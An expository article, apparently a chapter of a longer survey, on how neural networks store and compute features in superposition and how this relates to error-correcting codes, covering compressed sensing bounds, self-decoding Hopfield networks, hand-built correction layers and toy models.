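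Pairwise overlap is still not an exact counterpart of minimum distance, because the valid patterns in superposition are sums of directions. The three arrows at 120 degrees are as far apart as three arrows in a plane can be, but they cancel when all three features are equally active. Recovering the features depends on whether two different sets of k active features can produce nearly the same activation vector. The difference between two such vectors involves up to 2k directions. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse vector from a small number of measurements, therefore uses a stronger condition called restricted isometry. Under this condition, the encoder must roughly preserve the length of every combination of up to 2k features when mapping it into m dimensions. This ensures that two different sparse inputs always produce activation vectors that are separated from each other.

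Compressed sensing also resembles ordinary decoding, because both reduce many positions to a few numbers and rely on sparsity to recover the original pattern. The three checks of the Hamming code reduce seven positions to three bits, which are enough to locate an error because at most one position has flipped. In a neural network, the sparse set of active features corresponds to the sparse set of errors, and the activation vector corresponds to the results of the checks.

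### What each decoder needs

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) compare two ways of recovering features. The first is a linear readout, which uses a fixed probe vector for each feature that need not equal the feature's own direction. Suppose every reading must be correct to within ε, for every set of k active features with values between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions required grows almost with the square of k. If there are d features in total, on the order of k² log d dimensions are enough, and on the order of (k²/log k) log(d/k) are necessary. The lower bound assumes a fixed error tolerance and a k that is small compared with d.

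The k² comes from the worst case, in which all the active features shift a reading in the same direction. To keep the total error below ε, each overlap has to stay below about ε/k. Random overlaps shrink only as 1/√m, so m has to grow as k². Choosing better probe vectors does not avoid this growth. With too few dimensions, there is some feature whose reading is shifted by more than ε/k by each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these shift it in the same direction, so an input that activates those k together produces an error above ε.

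Sparse optimization needs far fewer dimensions. One version, basis pursuit, finds the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation vector. If the encoder satisfies a suitable restricted isometry condition, this recovers every input with k active features exactly, and on the order of k log(d/k) dimensions are enough. The three arrows in a plane do not satisfy the condition, and basis pursuit can fail on them. Feature values of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same activation vector, and basis pursuit returns the second because its sum is smaller, even if the first is the true one. If the decoder is restricted to nonnegative values, it returns (1, 1, 0).

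A network would have to run basis pursuit in its own layers, and one layer computes only weighted sums followed by a simple nonlinear function. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear probe does not significantly increase the number of features it can read. A ReLU can still help greatly when two rare features share a dimension, because their result concerns growth with k over all possible inputs.

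Most networks never meet most of those inputs. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, therefore asks only that the readout work with high probability for any one set of active features, when the directions are random and independent of that set. Contributions with random signs partly cancel, so interference grows as √(k/m) and no longer as k/√m. Without added noise, the readout succeeds with probability of at least 1 − δ if

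m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

For 10,000 features, an error tolerance of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1 percent, the constants in the proofs give these numbers of dimensions:

| Decoder and condition | 5 active | 50 active |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout, every possible set | about 3,700 | about 370,000 |
| Linear readout, any one set with 99 percent probability | about 580 | about 5,800 |
| Sparse optimization, every possible set | 38 times a constant | 265 times a constant |

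These numbers are sufficient but may be larger than necessary, and 370,000 certainly is, since 10,000 dimensions would be enough to give every feature its own. For five active features, a layer of 1,000 dimensions passes the second test but fails the first. Almost any given set of five can be read from it correctly, but there may be rare sets that can't. We can't tell from the theory whether real text tends to avoid those sets, because the directions in a trained network depend on which features occur together.

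Several layers could decode more features than one layer can. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative sparse decoders, which estimate the active features, subtract their contribution and correct the estimate. A language model might therefore pack its features too densely for a linear probe to detect them.

A decoder that has identified the active features can also remove most of the random noise from the activation vector. If five features are active, every vector they can produce lies in a five-dimensional subspace. In 1,000 dimensions, projecting the noisy vector onto that subspace removes 99.5 percent of the noise power on average. The remaining 0.5 percent slightly changes the strengths of the features, and no decoder can correct those changes if every strength is valid.

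### Sparse sums as engineered codes

Engineers have built codes this way. In *Sparse Regression Codes for Multi-terminal Source and Channel Coding* (2012), Venkataramanan and Tatikonda credit Barron and Joseph with introducing sparse superposition codes, whose codewords are sums of a few columns from a large dictionary. *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size* (2010) describes a version in which the sender divides the dictionary into L sections of B columns and picks one column from each. The message consists of these choices, so n transmitted numbers carry L log₂B bits. With five sections of 2,000 columns each, 1,000 transmitted numbers carry 54.8 bits, close to the 59.5 in the example above.

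Unlike the sum of two Hamming codewords, the sum of two different sparse codewords is not normally a valid codeword, because it contains up to ten columns instead of five. A decoder can detect this, and with enough dimensions it could identify all of the columns, but not which five belong together.

*Fast Sparse Superposition Codes have Exponentially Small Error Probability* (2012) proves that, for a channel that adds Gaussian noise of known strength, a practical decoder's probability of failure falls exponentially in L at any rate below the channel's capacity. Capacity is the highest rate at which reliable communication is possible. Superposition can therefore be an excellent error-correcting code if something decodes it. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) uses an identity from the theory of these codes to calculate how many dimensions a neural network needs when it makes many decisions from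 the same stored vector.

### Networks that do their own decoding

Most coding theory treats the decoder as a separate device and doesn't count the computation it needs as part of the code, but a neural network has to correct errors with its own neurons. The Hopfield network, one candidate for the clean-up step in Plate's scheme, does this for patterns stored in its connections. Its N neurons are each on or off, and they update one at a time. A neuron switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and off if the sum falls short. Each update lowers a quantity called the energy or leaves it unchanged, until the network settles in a stable state. If the stored patterns are stable states, a damaged pattern will tend to settle into the nearest one.

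In the simplest storage rule, the weight between two neurons is the number of stored patterns in which they agree minus the number in which they disagree. The input to each neuron is then a signal plus crosstalk, with the same formula as for a sum of random vectors. For 50 random patterns on 1,000 neurons, scaled so that the signal is 1, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.22. If 100 neurons start in the wrong state, the signal drops to 0.8, which is still 3.6 times the crosstalk's standard deviation. One round of updates then leaves fewer than one neuron wrong on average.

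The drawback is that a Hopfield network of N neurons can store at most on the order of N patterns if the user is free to choose them, whereas the number of codewords in a good N-bit code grows exponentially with N. Chaudhuri and Fiete set out to combine the two in *Bipartite expander Hopfield networks as self-decoding high-capacity error correcting codes* (2019).

They first show why a network cannot simply store the codewords of a standard code. If the energy is the number of failed checks in the Hamming code, every codeword has zero energy. Flipping a bit of a codeword that belongs to two checks makes both fail, and flipping it back repairs both. But three other single flips also reduce the number of failures, from two to one, and a network that follows any downhill path may take one of these and end up at the wrong codeword. As Hamming codes get longer, the probability of decoding incorrectly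 approaches 1.

They solve this by arranging the checks as an expander graph. The connections are random and sparse, so each neuron takes part in several checks and each check involves only a few neurons. Any small group of neurons takes part in a large number of different checks. If only a few neurons are wrong, most of their checks contain just one wrong neuron and fail, which makes the wrong neurons easier to find. The network sometimes flips a correct neuron on the way, but its energy keeps falling until the network reaches the right state. Each check is a small group of neurons that inhibit one another, each responding to a different permitted pattern.

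Every parity check halves the number of allowed states. The simulations used 0.95 checks per input neuron, so a network with 1,000 input neurons and 950 checks has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, stable states. A check on six neurons needs up to 32 extra neurons, which makes the network several times larger, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the network's total size. Recovery fails abruptly once the fraction of wrong neurons passes a threshold, and the transition becomes sharper in larger networks, as it does for good codes.

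The limit of about N patterns still holds, because the checks determine the 2⁵⁰ states and the user cannot choose them. The result proves that simple neurons can decode a strong code if the patterns have the right structure. It does not show whether the combinations of features that a trained network encounters in text have such a structure.

### Inferring redundancy from activations

Some researchers have applied coding theory to trained networks directly. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, use it to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. They start with a code that has no redundancy. If each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a value that carries H bits, the smallest possible number of dimensions per feature is

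1 − S + (1/H)(−S log₂S − (1 − S) log₂(1 − S))

For features that are active 1 percent of the time and carry 32 bits, the formula gives 0.0125 dimensions per feature, or 80 features per dimension. A code this dense has to share neurons between features and has no spare capacity to protect them from errors. Marshall and Kirchner found that the formula fits the small networks of Elhage and colleagues well, except in certain ranges where those networks kept a more robust, less compact arrangement.

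Error correction is worthwhile when a network is noisy. Marshall and Kirchner study dropout, a training technique that switches off a random fraction D of the neurons. If a layer can carry C bits and the code has no redundancy, about C(1 − D)ⁿ bits survive n layers with dropout. At 20 percent dropout, 11 percent of the information survives ten layers. If the network restores the damaged code at each layer, it can carry about C(1 − D) bits through any number of layers, or 80 percent of C in this example. They trained a very deep network to preserve its input under dropout, and its estimated information did not decay exponentially, so a network can learn to correct errors if training requires it.

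To measure redundancy in other networks, they compute the covariance matrix of a layer's activations and sort its eigenvalues from largest to smallest. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along one direction. In a very redundant linear code, a few directions have nearly all the variance, so the eigenvalues drop sharply after the first few. If there is no redundancy, they fall slowly. Real networks lie in between, and the i-th eigenvalue is roughly proportional to i^α. A more negative α means a steeper fall and, on this account, more redundancy.

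In an image network based on ResNet-18, α was slightly below −1 in the early layers, rose above −1 in the middle and fell to −1 or lower in the last layers. Training with more dropout generally made the fall steeper. It also made the spectra in the middle and late layers look more like a step, which Marshall and Kirchner take as a sign of an error-correcting code. They did not identify the code, and the step was less sharp than the one a linear code would produce. In GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, α stayed above −1 in every layer.

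The dropout comparison is the strongest part of this evidence, because it measures the effect of changing the noise. The spectrum alone is hard to interpret. A steep fall may come from the data, since natural images themselves have an exponent of about −1, and a slow fall, as in GPT-2 XL, doesn't rule out redundancy. In the earlier example of 10,000 independent features with random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is less than four times the smallest, so the spectrum looks like that of a code with no redundancy. Yet with five active features the layer carries only 59.5 bits and tolerates noise as strong as the signal. The eigenvalues reflect only linear redundancy, in which whole directions go unused, and not the redundancy that sparsity provides.

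### Feature channels

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, look for codes in the weights instead. According to their feature channel coding hypothesis, a network assigns each computed feature a set of neurons, which they call its code. To compute "x and y", the network connects both inputs to that feature's neurons with positive weights. Each neuron then computes ReLU(x + y − b), where b is large enough that one input alone has little or no effect. Different features have different codes, which may overlap.

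They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output on a formula that pairs up the inputs and is true if both members of at least one pair are on. The weights looked disordered until the researchers put the columns of paired inputs side by side and selected the neurons that push the output towards "true". Within each pair, the two columns were then nearly identical. Three of the codes were:

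| Pair of inputs | Neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| 3 and 11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| 9 and 13 | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| 5 and 12 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

Neuron 4 responds to four different pairs, so its activation alone does not identify which pair is on. If inputs 3 and 11 are on, six neurons respond. Inputs 3 and 4 do not form a pair. If they are on, only neurons 0 and 4 respond, and another neuron with a negative output weight cancels their effect.

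The three codes in the table, written as 16-bit strings, differ from one another in five or six places. If only one of them could occur at a time, a decoder could correct two flipped bits. But in the network several channels can be partly active at once, and the output neuron only adds up the evidence and never restores the hidden layer to a valid pattern. Spreading a feature over six neurons limits the influence of each one, which resembles a repetition code with a vote. However, the evidence for the channels comes from the weights and does not show how the network responds to damage.

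Adler and colleagues could use the codes to recover almost the entire formula whenever the network had learned it well. For each input, they found the column with the most similar absolute weights. Their example also shows that codes can overlap without a shortage of neurons, since there were 16 neurons for eight pairs, enough for each pair to have its own. They suggest that training finds overlapping solutions because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones.

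When the researchers added four-input clauses to the formula, networks with hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons began to make training errors once there were about as many clauses as hidden neurons. *Cracking the code* (2025), a Red Hat post by the same researchers, describes the reverse experiment, which kept 64 clauses and increased the hidden layer from 4 to 128 neurons. The expected pattern, with positive weights from all four inputs of a clause, occurred about twice as often as chance in the smallest networks and almost 1.7 times as often as chance in the largest. As the layer grew, each clause got more coding neurons and the error fell. This fits the researchers' explanation that small networks run out of room for codes, but wider networks could also improve for other reasons. All of these networks computed logical formulas, and the hypothesis remains speculative for language models.

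### The missing codebook

There is a serious objection to calling any of this error correction. An engineered code has a fixed list of codewords, a model of the channel's noise and a proof of how often decoding will fail, but a trained network comes with none of these. If researchers decide afterwards which activation vectors were valid, almost any stable behaviour could pass for error correction.

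One reply is that the activations may determine their own codebook. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that every activation vector is a sum of at most K features from a well-behaved dictionary, and that the inputs explore the combinations of features richly enough. Under these assumptions, any different dictionary that is efficient in both size and number of features per input must use at least 2K features for some inputs. The choice of features would then be a fact about the network, and the valid patterns would be the sparse sums of those features.

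*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why activations might have this form. Klindt and colleagues argue from identifiability theory that networks trained to classify their inputs represent the underlying features up to a linear transformation, and that compressed sensing can then recover those features. In one of their tests, adding an image network's representations of an elephant and a pink ball gave approximately its representation of a picture containing both. The proof assumes that hidden features generate the data, which Klindt and colleagues call "somewhat controversial", and that training reaches the best possible solution. Both replies also depend on the sums being accurate. If the dictionary leaves part of a real activation vector unexplained, a researcher can't tell whether that part is noise or information.

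The missing noise model matters less when an experimenter adds the noise, as with dropout. In normal operation, much of the error in a reading is interference from other features, which is the same every time the network sees the same input. Vompa's analysis treats random noise and interference as independent and adds their variances, which implies that a layer with heavy interference can tolerate little further noise. But related features tend to occur together, and their interference can add up in one direction. A correction that works against random noise may therefore fail against errors the network itself produces.

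The proven guarantees for sparse superposition codes cover dictionaries with random entries, such as Gaussian ones or the binomial ones in *Sparse Superposition Codes with Binomial Dictionary are Capacity-Achieving with Maximum Likelihood Decoding* (2025). The entries of a learned dictionary are not drawn at random. Shi and colleagues point out that before applying a recovery guarantee to a trained network, one has to check that its directions have the required property. Networks can be designed to resemble a code more closely, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a construction by Hänni and colleagues that alternates layers of computation with layers of error correction. Networks that nobody designed may still correct errors without such a proof, but how much they correct has to be measured for the kinds of disturbance one cares about.

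## Hand-built networks that correct their own interference

Interference between stored features causes errors only once, when the features are read. If a layer also computes with the features, each neuron adds up readings of several features, including the interference in those readings, and passes the result to the next layer. Interference that would be harmless in storage can therefore grow with depth.

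Suppose that the interference in each reading starts at 0.02, that every layer triples it, and that a reading above 0.5 counts as an active feature. After three layers, inactive features can pass for active ones. If a correction step after each layer divides the interference by ten, it shrinks instead:

| | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| After layer 1 | 0.06 | 0.06, reduced to 0.006 |
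| After layer 2 | 0.18 | 0.018, reduced to 0.0018 |
| After layer 3 | 0.54 | 0.0054, reduced to 0.00054 |

The correction only has to reduce the interference by more than each layer increases it. If it just halved the interference, the total would still rise by half per layer and pass 0.5 in the seventh. In a real network, the interference would not shrink towards zero, because every layer adds some. If each layer adds 0.02, the interference in the corrected network settles at about 0.029 after each computing layer, while in the uncorrected network it reaches 0.80 after three.

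### Computing every AND with shared neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed networks that compute and correct in this way. Their features are Boolean, either on (1) or off (0), and at most k of the d features are on at once. The basic task, which they call universal AND, is to determine for every pair of features whether both are on. The obvious solution gives each pair of features x and y its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x + y − 1). For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

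Their alternative shares neurons between pairs. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features, all with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. Its output is therefore the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. To read the AND of x and y, one averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

For example, take 10,000 neurons and let each feature join each neuron's subset with a chance of 5 percent. Any given pair then has about 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 neurons in common. If three of the 1,000 features are on, the average readings are:

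| State of the pair | Correct answer | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 | 1.05 |
| One on | 0 | 0.10 |
| Neither on | 0 | 0.007 |

The errors come from other active features in the same subsets. If x is on and y is off, a neuron should output 0, but it outputs 1 if its subset also contains one of the other two active features. This happens to about one neuron in ten. A threshold of 0.5 still separates the cases comfortably, and the network uses one fiftieth of the neurons that the obvious solution needs.

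This is redundancy by repetition. In the middle case, a pair with only one neuron would get a completely wrong answer about 10 percent of the time. With 25 neurons, a few wrong ones shift the average by about 0.1 because the others outweigh them, much as the correct copies outweigh a flipped bit in the repetition code. Each copy in that code belongs to one bit, but each neuron here serves about 1,250 different pairs, so the repetition takes far fewer neurons than separate copies would. Averaging also only reduces the error from a few wrong neurons, whereas a majority vote would remove it completely.

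Averaging makes unusually large errors less likely, but it does not lower the typical error of 0.10. Lowering that takes more neurons and smaller subsets. With 40,000 neurons and a chance of 2.5 percent, each pair still has 25 neurons, but an unwanted feature is only half as likely to be in any one of them, and the error falls to 0.05. In general, the error falls as one over the square root of the number of neurons.

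### How wide the layer must be when the inputs overlap

In this example, the layer receives each input feature separately. In a deep network the inputs are in superposition, so the layer must first read them from an activation vector. This requires no extra layer, because the weights that read the features and the weights that form the subsets combine into a single matrix. However, the readings still contain interference from other features.

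The paper gives two answers for how many neurons the layer must then have. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number is d^(2/3) in the abstract and √d in the second theorem, where d is the number of features. For 1 million features, that is 10,000 and 1,000 neurons, respectively.

The noise calculation in the appendix supports d^(2/3) for the random-subset design. For every pair to have some neurons in common, each feature must join a subset with a chance of at least about 1/√m, so each neuron adds up about d/√m readings. Each reading has interference of about 1/√m. If the signs are random, these errors add up to

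√(d/√m) × 1/√m = √d / m^(3/4)

This is small only if m is larger than about d^(2/3). At a width of √d, the noise would be about d^(1/8), which grows with the number of features and eventually exceeds the signal. The appendix derives the √d width in one line from a theorem in which the same letter stands for the number of feature pairs, not the number of features, and it does not check the noise condition for the new case.

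But the required width can grow more slowly than d^(2/3) in other designs. In another part of the appendix, Hänni and colleagues analyze an untrained layer with random positive and negative weights. To read the AND of x and y, one adds the outputs of the neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. If at most one feature is on, the two groups' outputs cancel on average. If both are on, the features' weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. The first group then has the larger average output because a ReLU discards negative values. For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the required width grows only as a power of log d.

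A random layer contains readable ANDs of features that nobody intended it to compute, so using a probe to find such an AND in a language model does not show that the model uses it. This design also has no correction step, and the d^(2/3) requirement applies again when the results have to be cleaned up for further layers.

### A layer that corrects without unpacking

An earlier section described a ReLU that removed negative interference but let a reading of 1.1 pass through unchanged. If the features are Boolean, a network can correct this reading by rounding it to 1, since the only valid values are 0 and 1. But rounding each feature separately takes at least one neuron per feature, and a layer in superposition has fewer neurons than features.

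Hänni and colleagues therefore round the neurons' values. Their correction layer assigns each feature a new random set of about √(m/k) neurons, each with a random sign of +1 or −1. With 10,000 neurons and four active features, each feature gets about 50. The layer uses a single matrix to read every feature from the old activation vector and write the reading, with the assigned signs, to that feature's neurons. Without interference, each neuron would now hold a whole number, usually 0. It would hold 1 or −1 if one of its features is on, and occasionally 2 or −2 if two are on.

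Interference shifts these values slightly, and a staircase function shifts them back. Its basic step is

3 × ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 × ReLU(x − 2/3)

which is exactly 0 for x below 1/3 and exactly 1 for x above 2/3. Several such steps together turn any value within 1/3 of a whole number between −2 and 2 into that number. A neuron that should hold 1 but receives 0.91 therefore outputs exactly 1. If every neuron rounds correctly, the result is a fresh sum of the active features' new directions, with no trace of the old interference. Three active features may share a neuron and exceed the staircase's range, but this is rare enough to cause only a small error.

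By the error-correction lemma, if a layer of m neurons represents up to about m^1.5 Boolean features in superposition and the interference is small enough, on the order of 1/√m, one correction layer returns the same features with the interference reduced by a polylogarithmic factor (a power of log m). The limit of m^1.5 is the earlier width requirement, m = d^(2/3), solved for d. The polylogarithmic factor corresponds to the ten in the opening example. Repeating the correction cannot reduce the interference to zero, because the new directions also overlap, which leaves an error of roughly √(k/m).

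Alternating correction with computation makes deep networks possible. An AND layer is enough for the computing step because any two-input logic gate is a weighted sum of its inputs, their AND and a constant. For example, "x or y" is x + y minus "x and y". The main theorem concerns a logic circuit with d features per stage and any depth up to a power of d. A network with about d^(2/3)k² neurons per layer and twice the circuit's depth can emulate it on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep at most k features active at every stage. The limit on active features excludes some simple circuits, such as those with many "not x" features where x is rarely on, because these features are nearly always on. Shi and colleagues note that the theorem comes with only a proof sketch and draft supporting material, so it is less secure than a theorem with a fully written proof.

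### How this differs from decoding a message

A receiver decodes a Hamming codeword into a four-bit message. The correction layer instead takes an activation vector in superposition and outputs a cleaner one, still in superposition. It never produces a list of which features are on. Such a list would need more neurons than the layer has, and the next layer doesn't need it because it can compute directly with the cleaner vector. The correction layer keeps an ongoing computation accurate, much as a repeater on a digital line restores the shape of each pulse without decoding the message.

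The correction layer also acts on each neuron separately, so it cannot detect a neuron that has already reached the wrong whole number. A Hamming decoder can detect a wrong bit, even though 0 and 1 are both valid values, because its checks connect several positions. In the network, repetition limits the damage from undetected errors, because the next readout averages over about 50 neurons and one wrong neuron shifts it by only about 0.02.

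The noise in this design also differs from a channel's because it comes mainly from other active features. The correction layer's random signs make the errors in different readings partly cancel. If a language model corrected its activations this way, small disturbances to them should have little effect, which an experimenter can check.

### Many small networks in one large one

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from logic gates to arbitrary small networks, which they call circuits. One large network contains many circuits that together have more neurons than it does, but only a few are active on any one input. The number of circuits that fit should depend on how many parameters the large network has, not how many neurons. If k circuits are active at once, the large network needs about k times as many parameters as all the circuits combined, ignoring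 logarithmic factors.

Two kinds of interference can disrupt this arrangement. The circuits' activations overlap in the residual stream, so an inactive circuit picks up a small signal from the others. Circuits also share neurons, and a neuron that two active circuits both use gets conflicting inputs and produces the wrong output. Bushnaq and Mendel reduce the second problem by copying each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network and averaging the copies, as in the AND construction.

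Their calculation for networks with several layers was wrong. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) report in *Circuits in Superposition 2* that errors grow too quickly from layer to layer in the original design, and they propose a new one. Each circuit neuron again has S copies. Neurons from the same circuit never share a copy, and neurons from two different circuits share at most one. If an active neuron and an inactive one share a copy, the average over the inactive neuron's S copies picks up at most 1/S of the active neuron's value.

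For example, suppose that the large network has 1,000 neurons per layer and each circuit has four. The first neurons of all the circuits then share a pool of 250, the second neurons share another 250, and so on. The number of copies changes the interference between the corresponding neurons of two circuits:

| Copies per neuron | Chance that two circuits collide | Size of the error if they do | Average squared error |
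|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.004 |

Spreading a circuit over more neurons replaces rare, fatal errors with common, small ones, without reducing the average power of the interference. Rounding can then remove the small errors, which is why it works well with repetition. The rule against sharing more than one copy also limits how far circuits can be spread. With five copies per neuron, at most 3,112 circuits could fit in the example, and the actual procedure for assigning neurons fits fewer.

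The most serious errors first appear in the second layer. In the first layer, signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones. In the second, these false signals pass through the inactive circuits' weights and return to the active circuits as noise. All the circuits' weights are always present, so the noise grows with the total number of circuits, not just the number of active ones. Without suppression, the noise would grow by a factor of about √(Tn/m) per layer, for T circuits of n neurons each in a layer of m neurons. With 500 circuits in the example, this factor is 1.4.

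Linsefors and Bushnaq suppress the noise with the flat part of the ReLU. They assume that an inactive circuit keeps its neurons' inputs below zero with some margin, so that a small false signal produces no output. Only neurons that belong to an active circuit can then pass noise on. The typical error at layer l is now about

√((l − 1)kTn²/m²)

where k is again the number of active circuits. For 500 circuits with one active, this is about 0.09 at the second layer and 0.20 at the sixth, if one takes the formula literally and ignores constant factors. Because the error grows with the square root of depth and no longer exponentially, the number of circuits can in theory increase with m²/n², apart from logarithms and the number of active circuits. For this example m²/n² is 62,500, although only 250 circuits would fit side by side without sharing.

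A hand-coded test, *Rotations in Superposition*, fell far short of this number. Each of its circuits rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, six times in a row. An ordinary rotation does not suppress noise, because it turns a small false input into an equally small false output. Each circuit therefore received an on-indicator, a number that is 1 if the circuit should run and 0 if it should not. When the indicator is 0, it forces the circuit's output to zero.

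The indicator itself needs correction. If each layer passed it on as ReLU(2a − 1), where a is its current value, any error below 1 would double each time. An indicator that started at 0.98 would fall to 0.96, 0.92, 0.84, 0.68, 0.36 and then 0, which would switch off an active circuit by the sixth layer. The test instead used a step made of two ReLUs, like the one in the correction layer. In the form

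ReLU(2a − 0.5) − ReLU(2a − 1.5)

it returns exactly 1 for anything above 0.75 and exactly 0 for anything below 0.25. The rotated vector gets no such treatment, because it can take any value within a circle and no rounding could separate signal from error.

The network worked, but with 1,000 neurons per layer and four per circuit, it was hard to fit in even about 500 circuits without the noise growing out of control in the first few layers. Once the noise is large enough to switch on an inactive circuit, that circuit adds more noise and can switch on others. One of the post's authors says the design works well when T(n/m)² is below 0.004. For a layer of this size, the limit is 250 circuits, exactly the number that would fit without sharing neurons. By the same rule, a layer of 10,000 neurons could hold 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing neurons, provided the rule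 still applies at that size.

These designs also limit the comparison with holograms. A diffuse hologram spreads a scene over its whole surface, but each AND in the first example uses only 25 of the 10,000 neurons. Linsefors expects every design that computes in superposition over several layers to use small groups of neurons, because a connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through. If she is right, a network that computes would benefit from spreading each feature over several neurons, but not over all of them. She and Bushnaq do not rule out that other operations in a transformer, such as normalization, could reduce noise in another way.

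### The cost of computing

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that, for a broad class of tasks, no design, however clever, can fit in exponentially many features. The argument counts how much information the network's parameters must contain, so it does not depend on the noise in any particular design.

In one task, a network must compute any chosen list of F ANDs and output the answers in the listed order. The same architecture has to handle every list, so only its parameters can determine which list it computes. The order alone allows F! possibilities, and distinguishing between them takes log₂(F!) bits, or roughly F log₂F. For a million ANDs, log₂(F!) is about 18.5 million bits. If a network stores them in a single square matrix with eight bits per weight, it needs at least about 1,520 neurons.

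A network with a fixed number of layers of m neurons and a fixed number of bits per weight has on the order of m² bits. It can therefore compute at most about m²/log m features, so computing F features takes at least about √(F log F) neurons. The bound still holds if the network may give wrong answers on a fixed fraction, below one half, of a specified set of test inputs. Representing F sparse features takes only on the order of log F dimensions, so computing features takes exponentially more neurons than representing them.

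Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to their limit. When at most two inputs are active, it computes any such list exactly with about √F log F neurons. It routes inputs that affect few outputs into overlapping groups of neurons assigned to those outputs. The feature channels in the previous section are the same technique, found in small trained networks. Each stage recovers its results exactly before encoding them again, so errors do not build up over many stages.

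Shi and colleagues point out that universal AND is a different task from the one their lower bound covers, which is why the universal-AND layer appears to break the bound at very large sizes. With d separate inputs, the layer makes about d²/2 ANDs readable, and the width it needs grows only as a power of log d, whereas the lower bound for that many ANDs grows slightly faster than d. Universal AND is one fixed function, so its parameters don't have to specify which pairs to compute. A subsequent layer's weights select the ANDs it needs. The self-decoding Hopfield network had a similar advantage, since the user could not choose its patterns.

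### From existence proofs to real networks

All the theorems of Hänni and colleagues assume Boolean features. Many properties of text may come in degrees, such as how formal a sentence is, and the staircase would destroy that information by rounding it. The assumption that features are sparse may also fail. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

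The results are also asymptotic: they describe how the required width grows as networks become very large, and the factors they leave out can be enormous. The bound for universal AND with separate inputs contains the eighth power of a logarithm, which Shi and colleagues put at about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. For an error of 0.1, this factor alone brings the bound to 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, more than the 5 × 10¹¹ needed to give every pair of features its own neuron. The smaller example above shows that the design can work with far fewer neurons than its proof requires, but one has to check this for each size.

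With 10,000 neurons and four active features, the correction layer's limit of m^1.5 suggests a million features. But if nearly every neuron is to stay within 1/3 of the right whole number, the noise calculation allows only about 3,500 features, fewer than the number of neurons. This layer would begin to support superposition only at widths on the order of 100,000 neurons. A better design might need fewer, as the exact network of Adler and Shavit suggests, but the exponent of 1.5 is a poor guide to the capacity of layers of ordinary size.

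Real networks may not need to come close to these limits. *Rotations in Superposition* suggests that many memorized facts can share a circuit. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so a model need not use separate circuits for them. In early work on splitting the parameters of GPT-2 Small into independent parts, Bushnaq rarely found more of the simplest parts than a layer has neurons. He doubts that any current model gets near the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight. These are preliminary impressions, and he expects wider models to have more circuits per neuron.

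The proofs also concern networks with hand-chosen weights. They show that a network can correct its own interference while it computes, but not that training would produce such weights. To test that, researchers train small networks on similar tasks, as *Compressed Computation* (2025) does for universal AND.

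## Small trained networks: what they do with interference

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a measure of its errors on the training task. This can produce a network that corrects interference, leaves out some features, or arranges the rest so that their interference does no harm. To find out which of these happens, researchers train networks small enough to inspect weight by weight, often on features they designed themselves.

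### The 2022 toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to squeeze n features into m dimensions and then rebuild them. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list of feature values x by a matrix W to get m activations, and reads them with the same matrix turned around:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and b contains a bias for each feature, a constant that shifts its reading up or down. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

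With 20 features, five dimensions and no sparsity, the network represents the five most important features and drops the rest. A version without the ReLU does the same however sparse the features are. As the features become sparser, the ReLU network starts to represent extra ones, first by pointing two features in opposite directions along one dimension and later in more complicated arrangements.

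To study these arrangements, the researchers made 400 features equally important and equally sparse and gave the network 30 dimensions. They then calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself. For directions of length 1, this is one divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with every feature, including itself. The results clustered at a few values, each of which matches a regular shape:

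| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they share | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The triangle is the earlier example of three arrows at 120 degrees. Different shapes occupy perpendicular parts of the space, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own shape. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this tidy geometry is at least partly specific to their toy model.

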